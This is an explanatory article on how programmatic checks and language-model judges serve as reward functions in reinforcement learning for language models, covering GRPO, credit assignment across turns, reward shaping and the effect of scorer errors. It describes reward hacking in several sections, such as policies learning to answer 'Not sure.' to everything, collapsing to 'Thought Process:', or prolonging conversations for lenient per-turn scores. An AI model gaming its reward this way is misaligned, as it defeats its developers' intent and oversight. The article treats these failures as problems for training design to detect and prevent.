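# Programmatic checks and language-model judges as reward functions for training model behaviour

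## The training loop and the two kinds of scorer

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a numerical score for each attempt. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more common. Developers apply this method to language models after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They use it to improve models' mathematics and programming, and to shape behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests or admitting doubt.

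Researchers call the model being trained the policy. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task. It consists of one or more turns, each a response by the policy followed by a reply from a user, a tool or some other environment. The scorer turns a response into a number. It may be a program, such as a test suite, or a second language model that reads and grades the response. The training algorithm receives only the number, so a quality that doesn't affect the score has no direct influence on what the policy learns.

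### One training step

In a single-turn task, the trainer might give the policy a word problem whose answer is 42 and sample four responses, which differ because sampling involves chance. If the first response ends in 42 and the other three end in wrong numbers, a scorer that compares the final number with 42 gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

A raw reward is hard to use alone, because a 1 means little on a problem that the policy always solves and a great deal on one that it nearly always fails. The algorithm therefore compares each reward with a baseline, and the result is the advantage. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the baseline is the average of the group:

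```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

Here G is the number of responses, r_i is the reward of response i, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. In the example the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1. A worked example in a course by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, does so. The same four rewards would then give +1.5 and −0.5.)

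The optimizer then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of the correct response more probable and those of the wrong responses less probable. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the policy assigned each one a probability when it wrote the response. Every token in a response has the same advantage, including the tokens of a sound step in a solution that later went wrong. Two restraints keep the policy from changing too abruptly. Clipping, which comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), removes the incentive to move a probability far from its old value in one update. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the policy close to a reference copy of itself. After the update, the trainer samples new responses from the changed policy.

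*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, using 32 questions per step and 16 responses to each question, or 512 responses per step. When a rollout has several turns, the trainer must also decide how much a late reward counts towards an early response, usually with a discount factor that shrinks the reward for each turn of delay.

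The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come from each point in a response, and computes advantages from those predictions. GRPO drops the critic, which is usually about as large as the policy, and uses the group average instead.

Dividing by the standard deviation preserves only the relative spacing of a scorer's grades. If a language model grades four responses 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the advantages are +1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. Grades of 0.64, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59 would give exactly the same advantages. When four responses are about equally good, small random differences in a judge's grades can therefore become full-sized training signals. With a right-or-wrong check, if all the responses pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO,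 Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated from recorded solve rates on some 215,000 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Of the two variants in their title, Dr. GRPO drops the division and DAPO discards the unanimous groups.

The algorithm can also change behaviour in ways that no scorer rewards. The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each response, so a long wrong response is penalised less per token than a short wrong one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may account for part of the growth in response length that DeepSeek observed. If a model trained to be brief still writes long responses, the algorithm may be the cause rather than the scorer.

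### Programmatic checks

A programmatic check is a scorer written as code. The most common kind is answer matching, in which the program extracts the final answer, puts it in a standard form, and compares it with a reference answer by string rules, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. DeepSeek required the policy to put its final answer in a specified format, for instance inside a box, so the program could find it. The company left mathematical proofs out of its training set because their correctness is hard to determine.

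For code, the scorer can run the response. DeepSeek's coding data included 17,000 competition problems with hidden test cases and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks drawn from real GitHub issues, where the repaired program had to pass all its unit tests. For some competition problems without public tests, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test cases. DeepSeek then used known correct submissions to remove faulty cases, and kept cases that known incorrect submissions failed.

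A proof checker is a small program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. It is about as strict as a scorer gets. However, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of scorer errors, that the checker certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. The statement itself may not capture the intended problem.

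Other rules score the form of a response. A format rule may require the policy to put its reasoning between designated tags. A length rule may reward a target length, or brevity in correct answers. DeepSeek also used a language rule, which set the reward to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. Designers often add such rules to a correctness check. For example, *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) uses a reward of 1.1 for a correct response with good formatting, 1.0 for a correct one with bad formatting, 0.1 for a wrong one with good formatting, and 0 for the rest.

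Under GRPO, a format bonus of 0.1 can affect training as much as a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer. If all four responses are wrong and one is well formatted, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as when one response in four was correct. The policy therefore learns only formatting from problems that are too hard for it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, notes that explicit format rewards may be unnecessary in some cases and may encourage the policy to game them.

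Code can also award partial credit. For an addition task, *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards* (Padula and Soemers, 2024) used a reward that falls smoothly as the error grows. An exact answer earns 1, a sum that is off by 10 earns about 0.54, and an invalid expression earns 0.

### Language-model judges

A language-model judge is a scorer that is itself a language model, which a developer has either fine-tuned or simply prompted to grade responses. The oldest form in wide use is the reward model trained on preferences. People, or another model, compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then takes a language model, attaches a small layer that outputs one number, and trains it to give the preferred response the higher number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard formula,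 the Bradley–Terry model, for the probability that response A beats response B:

```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))
```

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a response that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the preferred response, over the recorded comparisons. Only the difference between two scores has meaning, which suits GRPO because it subtracts the group average. Two related reward models don't need paired responses. An outcome reward model learns from responses labelled right or wrong, and a process reward model learns from labels on each step of the reasoning.

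A reward model of this kind outputs a number with no explanation, and its criteria are implicit in the comparisons it was trained on, whereas a prompted judge uses written criteria. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe describes the usual setups, in which the judge either picks the better of two responses or scores a single response, say from 1 to 5. In either case, the developer may supply a reference answer, so that the judge assesses agreement with that answer instead of quality in general. This helps most where a string comparison would fail, such as when a correct chemical explanation is worded unexpectedly.

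The developer may also give the judge a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and code computes the weighted average of the marks. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives all the criteria and weights together and gives one overall score. Explicit aggregation lets a designer trace a score to the criteria that produced it, though the weights need tuning. The two kinds of scorer overlap, since a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check is a programmatic check. A hybrid scorer combines both kinds, for instance by using code to count the words and a judge to assess the tone.

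Judges also differ in whether they reason before the verdict. A direct judge outputs its score immediately, or the developer reads off the probability it assigns to each possible verdict. A reasoning judge first writes an analysis. DeepSeek's prompt for comparing two responses told the judge to write its own answer, compare both responses with it, correct any mistakes, and only then choose one of five verdicts ranging from "significantly better" to a tie. DeepSeek ran each comparison four times with the order of the responses randomised, because judges tend to favour one position, and averaged the results. It then trained a reward model on these verdicts and used that model to score the policy. Reasoning first generally improves verdicts. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested models on 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and found that it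 significantly improved the larger models' choices. A developer can also inspect the written analysis when a score looks odd, but each score takes many more tokens to produce.

### One response, scored both ways

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer briefly and say when it is unsure. A user asks when the University of Oxford was founded. This is a good test because the university has no clear founding date, although teaching existed there by 1096. The policy gives a nearly ideal answer: "Nobody knows the exact year, but Oxford had teaching by 1096."

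A program for the target behaviour might run to 15 lines:

```python
import re

HEDGES = ["not sure", "unsure", "not certain", "don't know"]

def score(response):
    text = response.lower()
    words = re.findall(r"[\w']+", text)
    if not words:
        return 0.0
    reward = 0.0
    if len(words) <= 25:
        reward += 0.5
    if any(h in text for h in HEDGES):
        reward += 0.5
    return reward
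```

The program counts 11 words and awards half a point for brevity. It finds none of its four phrases and awards nothing for doubt, so the response gets 0.5. A judge could instead use a rubric with three criteria: the response is no longer than it needs to be (weight 1), it expresses doubt where the facts are in doubt (weight 1), and it states correctly what is known (weight 2). A competent judge would pass the response on all three, for a score of 1.0.

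The consequences appear when the response is in a group of four. The judge's scores below are those an ideal judge would give using the rubric.

| Response | Program: score | Program: advantage | Judge: score | Judge: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody knows the exact year, but Oxford had teaching by 1096." | 0.5 | −0.30 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| "Oxford opened in 1850. I'm not sure." | 1.0 | +0.90 | 0.5 | 0 |
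| "Not sure." | 1.0 | +0.90 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 80 words that give 1096 as the founding year, without any doubt | 0 | −1.51 | 0 | −1.41 |

With the program as scorer, the update makes the best response less likely and the false date more likely. The developer could add "nobody knows" and "historians disagree" to the list of phrases, but the program would still miss an "I don’t know" typed with a curly apostrophe. The program is good at counting. It applies the same 25-word limit to every response throughout training, and anyone can read the rule.

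The judge can recognise doubt in any wording and can notice that 1850 is absurd, but it also makes errors. Wolfe lists a bias towards longer responses, which is a problem when the target is brevity, and poor grading of questions that the judge cannot answer itself. A judge that knows little medieval history might well pass "historians disagree, but the charter of 1096 settles it", although there was no such charter. The rubric also gives a false date with a hedge the same score as a plain "Not sure.", which few developers would want, and even a perfect judge following the rubric would score them equally.

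Both scorers grade whether the text expresses doubt, and the judge can also assess whether the subject warrants it. Neither has access to the policy's confidence. To tell whether the policy was unsure, the trainer would need further evidence, such as how closely the policy's answers agree when it is asked the same question many times.

### False positives, false negatives and reward hacking

A false negative is a good response that the scorer rejects, like the Oxford answer that lost its half point for doubt. A false positive is a bad response that the scorer accepts, like the hedged 1850 answer. In mathematics, a common false negative occurs when a checker compares strings and rejects "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". Weak unit tests produce false positives by accepting broken programs. Gupta and Joshi also report that some language-model judges approved a response consisting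 of a single colon.

Training can make a rare error common. Reward hacking means raising the training reward, the score on which the policy trains, without doing what the designer wanted. With the 15-line program, the easiest way to do this is to answer "Not sure." to every question, which earns full marks. The policy has to produce that response by chance first, because an update can only reinforce responses that the policy sampled. An exploitable error is a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the judge tended to reward generic openings to a chain of reasoning, and by the end 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

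Experimenters cannot detect reward hacking from the training reward alone, because that reward rises whether the model is successfully hacking it or actually improving. They therefore often track a reference reward as well, which is the score from a more trusted grader that is not used to update the model. When the training reward rises and the reference reward stalls or falls, hacking is the first thing to suspect.

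### History

The first scorers were hand-written rules. The classic problems of reinforcement learning were games and simulated control tasks, in which a designer could define success in code. Nobody could do that for helpfulness in conversation, so from 2017 onwards researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which typically trains a reward model on tens of thousands of human comparisons. Later methods brought back written rules as instructions to graders. *AutoRule* (2025) recounts that DeepMind's Sparrow combined a preference model with a second model trained on human raters' reports of rule violations. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human labels for harmlessness with the choices of a language model, which compared pairs of responses under about ten written principles. They trained the reward model on these choices and human labels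 for helpfulness.

Hand-written scorers then came back into use for language models. Padula and Soemers trained small models to write positive film reviews, once with a learned sentiment model as scorer and once with a rule-based sentiment program, and two of their three models improved steadily under either. Their arithmetic task went badly, and they concluded that direct reinforcement learning might suit minor adjustments better than new skills. Later results soon cast doubt on that conclusion. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a checking function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer. A few months later DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, trained with rewards for accuracy and format alone, had gone from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek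 had avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them. It had also started from a far larger and stronger base model than Padula and Soemers had, which probably explains much of the difference. From 2025 onwards researchers used rubrics to extend the approach to fields without an answer key. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, an early example that Wolfe describes, a language model wrote a separate list of 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, and a judge scored the policy's responses against it.

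## How future rewards are discounted and credited to earlier responses

A policy that works over several turns often does something useful well before any reward arrives. A coding model may spend its first turn reading files, which earns nothing, and fix the bug two turns later. To give the reading some credit, the trainer computes a return for each turn. The return is the sum of the rewards from that turn onward, with later rewards usually counted for less:

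```
R_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + … = Σ γ^(i−t)·r_i   (i runs from t to the last turn)
```

Here r_i is the reward for turn i, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each turn's return equals its own reward plus γ times the next turn's return, so a trainer can compute the returns backwards from the last turn. The sum leaves out rewards from before turn t because the policy's response at turn t cannot change them.

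Training on single responses rarely requires discounting rewards or crediting them to earlier steps. The scorer gives one reward after the last token and the discount factor γ is 1, so every token has the same return. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) shows that the basic update is then the same whether one treats the whole response or each token as an action. The two updates differ once individual steps have their own rewards. Weighting every step by the total reward for the sequence then includes rewards from before that step, which only add noise. Jang explains that developers still tend to score the whole response because passing the tests or being helpful usually depends on the whole response, and scores for single tokens are often badly specified.

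When a rollout has several turns, the credit assignment problem is to determine which turn earned the reward. In *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, the policy plays text-based games of 30 turns or more and receives a reward only at the end. The discount factor γ is 1, so all the turns share the outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, puts typical agent rollouts at 10 to 100 turns or more. If every turn shares the outcome, one wrong tool call at turn 3 can bring the same penalty on dozens of correct calls after it. Training can still work because the wrong call will appear more often in failures than in successes, but it may take a great many rollouts for the difference to show.

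### Discounting per token and per turn

A turn is a string of tokens, so rewards can be discounted per turn or per token. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) describes these as two nested decision processes, one in which each action is a whole turn and one in which each action is a token. The same discount factor γ has very different effects in the two. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 tokens away keeps 0.7% of its value when discounted per token, while a reward five turns away keeps 95% when discounted per turn.

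Discounting per token also means that later rewards are discounted more after a long turn than after a short one. *SHAPE* (2026) uses this deliberately, applying a length-dependent discount within a single chain of reasoning to discourage long passages that make little progress. To avoid this effect, a trainer can discount only between turns and give every token in a turn the same advantage. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) first sets how much credit a turn deserves, then separately decides how to spread that credit over the turn's tokens. From here on, γ is per turn.

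### Three ways to place the rewards

Suppose that a policy takes three turns to write a program, and that the turns would score 0, 0.8 and 1.5. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, distinguish three ways to pay such scores out. With γ = 1 they give these returns:

| Placement | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
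| One reward at the end, for the final result only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All scores merged into one total at the end | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| A reward at each turn | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The merged and per-turn placements add up to the same total, so they rank whole rollouts the same way. But only the merged placement credits turn 3 with the 0.8 that turn 2 had already earned, which is the kind of noise Jang describes.

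Ordinary GRPO needs one number per rollout, so it fits the first two placements. Per-turn rewards need a baseline for each turn. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the group's average return at the same turn number. This takes little compute but is rough, because the rollouts have different histories by turn 3, and an excellent third turn after a bad start may still come out below average. MT-GRPO, Wei and colleagues' variant, instead samples several responses from the same history at every turn, which requires 8³ = 512 rollouts for groups of eight over four turns. PPO avoids both problems because its critic makes a separate prediction from each rollout's own history.

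Where the reward is placed limits which scorers can be used. A single reward at the end requires grading only the finished result, and a test suite or an answer match is often enough. The other two placements need scores for intermediate turns, and a program can supply those only if a turn produces something it can check, such as code that compiles, a changed database or a retrieved document that contains the answer. *PARL-MT* (2025) trains models to call functions during a conversation and uses code to check each call's template, its function name and arguments, and whether it put the environment into the correct state.

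Hu and colleagues go further, but only by designing their tasks to suit the scorer. Their software first generates a complete correct solution, such as a clean retail database, and then corrupts the input files that the policy will receive. Because the correct state after each stage is known, a program can grade the policy's files after every turn. Most tasks don't come with a known correct state for each stage. If the policy asks the user a clarifying question, there may be nothing to check, and code can only give zero reward or apply a crude rule, such as a reward of 0.1 for any question.

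A language-model judge can grade any turn it can read. In their search experiments, Wei and colleagues use a program to compare the final answer with the accepted answers, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to grade the earlier turns.

A language-model judge can grade a turn as it stands or estimate how much the turn will help later. The second kind of score is already an estimate of the return, so a trainer who discounts and sums these scores across turns will count the same expected success once for every turn that leads up to it.

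Estimates of how much a response will help later are also hard to verify by reading. Choudhury trains a model to predict the average return that followed a given turn when the policy played on, rather than relying on a judge's opinion. The policy could still exploit this predictor. When the predictor was trained on 10,000 rollouts, the policy's success rate in a household text game eventually fell from 82% to 70% while the predicted score kept rising. Zhang argues that a judge's step scores remain proxies unless someone calibrates them in a similar way, by continuing from the turn and seeing what happens. Zhang also proves that a transcript may not show even whether an action helped or hurt. If a hidden fact about the environment determines both what the policy does and what a different action would have led to, two different environments can produce identical transcripts and outcomes, and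 no judge could tell them apart from the text.

### What different values of γ reward

With γ = 0.4 and the same per-turn rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1.5, the last turn's return is its own reward, 1.5. The second turn's return is 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.4, and the first turn's is 0 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56. Whether 0.56 is good depends on the returns of other rollouts, so the table adds a second rollout, B, which makes a quick patch worth 0.5 and never improves on it.

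| | Reward | Return, γ = 0 | Return, γ = 0.4 | Return, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout A, turn 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| Rollout A, turn 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Rollout A, turn 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Rollout B, turn 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.5 |
| Rollout B, turn 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Rollout B, turn 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With γ = 0, each turn is credited only with its own score. Training discourages A's first turn, although that turn may have made the later rewards possible. With γ = 1, a turn gets full credit for all later rewards, no matter how much later they come, so A's first turn is credited with 2.3 and B's with 1.5. A's first turn would get that credit even if the second turn had started over and used nothing from it.

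With γ = 0.4, A's first turn gets some credit for the later success but still scores lower than B's, at 0.56 against 0.78. A's turn scores higher once γ exceeds about 0.57. A low discount factor thus favours turns that are rewarded soon, and a designer who wants the policy to do groundwork has to set γ high enough for the groundwork to score higher.

A fair comparison sets first turns against first turns, because early turns have more rewards ahead of them. If the trainer instead used the average of all six returns at γ = 1 as the baseline, it would be about 1.52. The return for A's final turn would fall just below that, so the update would make the turn slightly less likely even though it earned the highest reward of any turn.

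### How scorer errors add up

Summing rewards over turns also sums the scorer's mistakes. Suppose a judge is lenient and adds a constant b to every turn's true score. In the return of a turn with n turns left, counting itself, the error is

```
b + γb + γ²b + … + γ^(n−1)·b = b·(1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ)
```

With b = 0.1 and n = 4, this comes to 0.16 at γ = 0.4. At γ = 1 the fraction is undefined, but the sum on the left is nb = 0.4.

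Suppose next that the judge is right on average but that each score contains an independent random error with variance σ². Multiplying an error by γ multiplies its variance by γ², so the variance of the error in the return is

```
σ²·(1 − γ^(2n)) / (1 − γ²)
```

or nσ² when γ = 1. If the typical error on one turn (the standard deviation) is 0.1, then over four turns it becomes 0.11 at γ = 0.4 and 0.2 at γ = 1. Bias therefore builds up faster than noise. Over 30 undiscounted turns, a bias of 0.1 grows to 3, while noise of 0.1 grows only to 0.55. The independence assumption is generous to the judge, though. If a judge overrates a certain style of writing and the policy keeps to that style throughout a rollout, the errors all point the same way and add up like a bias.

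If the only check comes at the end and a weak test suite accepts a broken program, the error enters each turn's return once, so it doesn't accumulate as the rollout gets longer. With γ = 1, however, every turn receives the full error.

GRPO subtracts the group's average return, which removes a constant per-turn bias only when all rollouts have the same number of turns, because every return then contains the same error. Suppose a group has four rollouts with the same total true reward, two with 2 turns and two with 6. With b = 0.1 and γ = 1, the lenient judge adds 0.2 to the short rollouts' returns and 0.6 to the long ones'. The average error is 0.4, so the short rollouts are 0.2 below the baseline and the long ones 0.2 above it. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is also 0.2, giving advantages of −1 for the short rollouts and +1 for the long ones, the same as a bias of 0.001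 would give.

A lenient judge can reward a policy for prolonging a conversation, for example by answering half of a question and offering to continue. A judge that is too harsh on every turn rewards stopping early. Discounting weakens these incentives. At γ = 0.4, the returns for the first turns of the 2-turn and 6-turn rollouts differ by only 0.026, compared with 0.4 without discounting, and real differences in quality would usually have a larger effect.

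This arithmetic shows the direction of the incentive, not how often trained policies follow it. It also applies to an accurate scorer that gives some reward for every decent turn, which is one reason designers penalize turns. PARL-MT subtracts a fixed penalty for each function call. In Wei and colleagues' search experiments, the judge is instructed to award up to 0.4 for a well-formed, useful search and subtract 0.1 for every search so far. Without the penalty, the number of turns became excessive or erratic. That fits the arithmetic, but a positive reward for each useful search could explain it even if the judge made no errors.

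### Progress scores that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewards for intermediate progress can also change which policy is best. Lecture slides on reward shaping by Klassen (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, one step forward and one step back together earn −1 + 3 − 1 = +1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. A language model that gets a bonus whenever a turn "makes progress" could similarly collect it by repeatedly breaking and repairing a program.

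Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Let the state s be everything that has happened so far, including the condition of any files, and let the potential Φ(s) be any score of that state. The designer may then add, for a turn that leads from state s to state s′,

```
F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

In Klassen's example with γ = 1, a step forward now earns a bonus of 3 and a step back loses an extra 3, so a round trip gains nothing from the shaping. Over a whole rollout, the intermediate potentials cancel. For three turns, the added terms sum to (γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀. The starting potential Φ₀ is the same for every rollout of the task, so it cannot favour one policy over another.

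The potential assigned to a rollout's final state can change which ending earns the most reward. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 0 and the other worth 100. If the designer gives them potentials of 1,000 and 10 respectively, the worthless ending earns the higher shaped return for any discount factor γ above 10/99. Grześ avoids this by setting the potential to zero wherever a rollout stops. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the same condition for histories made of turns, and adds that the shaping bonus and the return must use the same γ.

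When both conditions hold, the best policy stays the best for any potential. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, an added reward of any other form may change which policy is best.

A judge's raw progress scores generally fail this test. Suppose the judge scores how complete the task is after each turn, from 0 to 1, and the trainer uses that score as the reward. This rewards the level of Φ, but the theorem allows rewards only for changes in Φ, a contrast that *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws for simpler control tasks. A policy that reaches 0.8 and then idles for five turns collects another 4.0 at γ = 1, whereas finishing the task would end the rewards. Asking the judge whether each turn made progress is no better unless the judge also subtracts credit when the policy undoes its work.

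The trainer can fix this by storing the judge's score for each state, rewarding each step with γ times the new score, minus the old score, and setting the final state's score to zero. The intermediate scores then cancel exactly in the discounted return, even if they are wrong, provided that each state's stored score is used both times. A judge that overrates every state by b shifts every return by −b, however many turns remain, so the overrating no longer creates an incentive to prolong the conversation. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related method in which a language model defines a progress function for each subtask and the policy's reward includes the differences in that function's value.

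The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the ranking given by some original reward, so it doesn't apply when the judge's scores are the only reward. It also doesn't cover how quickly the model learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a common family of algorithms, shaping amounts to starting with different estimates of future reward, and poor estimates can slow learning. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the reward still to come under the best policy.

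When GRPO gives each rollout a single reward, safe shaping has no effect, because it adds the same −Φ₀ to every rollout and the baseline subtracts it again. Hu and colleagues therefore deliberately break the condition that makes shaping safe. They keep the final potential and add a quarter of it to the reward, so a rollout that passes receives 1.25 and one that fails receives at most 0.25. The policy can then learn even from groups in which every rollout fails. If it solves a task 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight fail completely. In 24 groups of eight on a data-cleaning task, no rollout received the pass reward, but the progress score varied within every group.

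However, the progress score can change the ranking of policies. A policy that passes 10% of the time and gets 90% of the way when it fails earns 0.33 on average, while one that passes 20% of the time and gets only 10% of the way when it fails earns 0.27. Hu and colleagues show that such a reversal can happen only when the pass rates are less than 20 percentage points apart. They also note that when every rollout in a group fails, the progress score is the whole objective. They consider this safe only because their program measures exact progress towards a known answer. A judge's estimate of progress would have the same influence over those groups without that safeguard.

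## What theory predicts when a scorer makes mistakes

The simplest theory of scorer errors covers single-turn tasks with a right answer. Let r* be the reward the designer intends, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let r̃ be the reward the scorer gives, also 1 or 0. The false-positive rate ρ+ is the probability that the scorer accepts a wrong response, and the false-negative rate ρ− is the probability that it rejects a correct one. The theory assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct, as if the scorer graded perfectly and then flipped some verdicts at random.

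### Random errors shrink the learning signal

On average, a wrong response scores ρ+ and a correct one scores 1 − ρ−. One formula covers both cases:

```
E[r̃ | r*] = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)·r*
```

If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, the average score in a large group is the same expression with p in place of r*. GRPO subtracts that average:

```
[ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)·r*] − [ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)·p] = J·(r* − p)

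where J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−
```

A perfect scorer would give r* − p, and an imperfect one gives J times that on average. The separate ρ+ term drops out because it raises every response's expected score equally. J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the rate at which correct responses pass minus the rate at which wrong ones do. It is 1 for a perfect scorer, 0 for a coin toss, and negative if wrong responses pass more often than correct ones.

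With ρ+ = 0.1, ρ− = 0.2 and p = 0.25, correct responses score 0.8 on average, wrong ones score 0.1, and the whole group averages 0.275. Correct responses are therefore 0.525 above the group average and wrong ones 0.175 below it. Both differences are 0.7 times what they would be with a perfect scorer, which would give 0.75 and 0.25.

Gupta and Joshi report measured error rates from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. On MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. A language-model scorer had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. If these errors were random, the checker's signal would be about 1.8 times as strong as the language-model scorer's.

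GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the errors multiply the average update by

```
J·σ/σ̃,   σ = √(p(1 − p)),   σ̃ = √(m(1 − m)),   m = ρ+ + J·p
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ that of the rewards the scorer gives, whose mean is m. For the two MATH-500 scorers, the formula gives these shares of the clean update:

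| Policy's pass rate p | Rule checker (J = 0.896) | Language-model scorer (J = 0.502) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 31% |
| 50% | 90% | 51% |
| 90% | 68% | 37% |

The language-model scorer does worst on hard problems. When the policy is right 10% of the time, 78% of the responses this scorer accepts are wrong, because so many of the responses it scores are wrong. The rule checker does worst on easy problems, where there are many correct responses for it to reject by mistake. If two scorers have the same J, but one makes only false positives and the other only false negatives, the formula implies that the false positives do more harm than the false negatives when the pass rate is below 50%, and less when it is above 50%.

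The formula describes very large groups. In small groups, false negatives do extra damage because they can turn a group with one correct response into a group with no reward, from which GRPO learns nothing. *TinyV* (2025) rechecked rollouts with a language model during training and found fewer all-wrong groups than the rule-based checker had, particularly early on.

### Slower learning, drift or collapse

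Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether random errors only slow training or also change where it ends. Their analysis is a mean-field one, which replaces the random contents of each group with averages. In its simplest form, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response, the pass rate p changes at the rate

```
dp/dt = η·(J/σ̃)·p²·(1 − p)²
```

where η is the learning rate. The term J/σ̃ is the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses. The factor p²(1 − p)² makes learning slow when the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds, and stops it entirely when the policy never produces a correct response.

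Everything in the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the pass rate rises or falls. If J is above zero, the pass rate climbs towards 100%, however noisy the scorer. At J = 0 it drifts with no direction, and below zero it falls towards 0%. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning without changing where it ends up. They estimate that at J = 0.5 the policy needs roughly twice as many steps to follow the same path.

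They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 10,239 Python problems. Test suites determined whether each program was correct, and they then flipped these verdicts at random at chosen rates. They used groups of eight and no Kullback–Leibler penalty, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
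|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction matches the prediction in every row. The collapse at J = −0.1 is much larger than the equation predicts, since the initial push towards wrong answers was only about a fifteenth as strong as a perfect scorer's push towards right ones. One possible reason, according to Rad and colleagues, is that responses over the length limit scored zero even if they were on course to be correct, which would lower J further as responses got longer.

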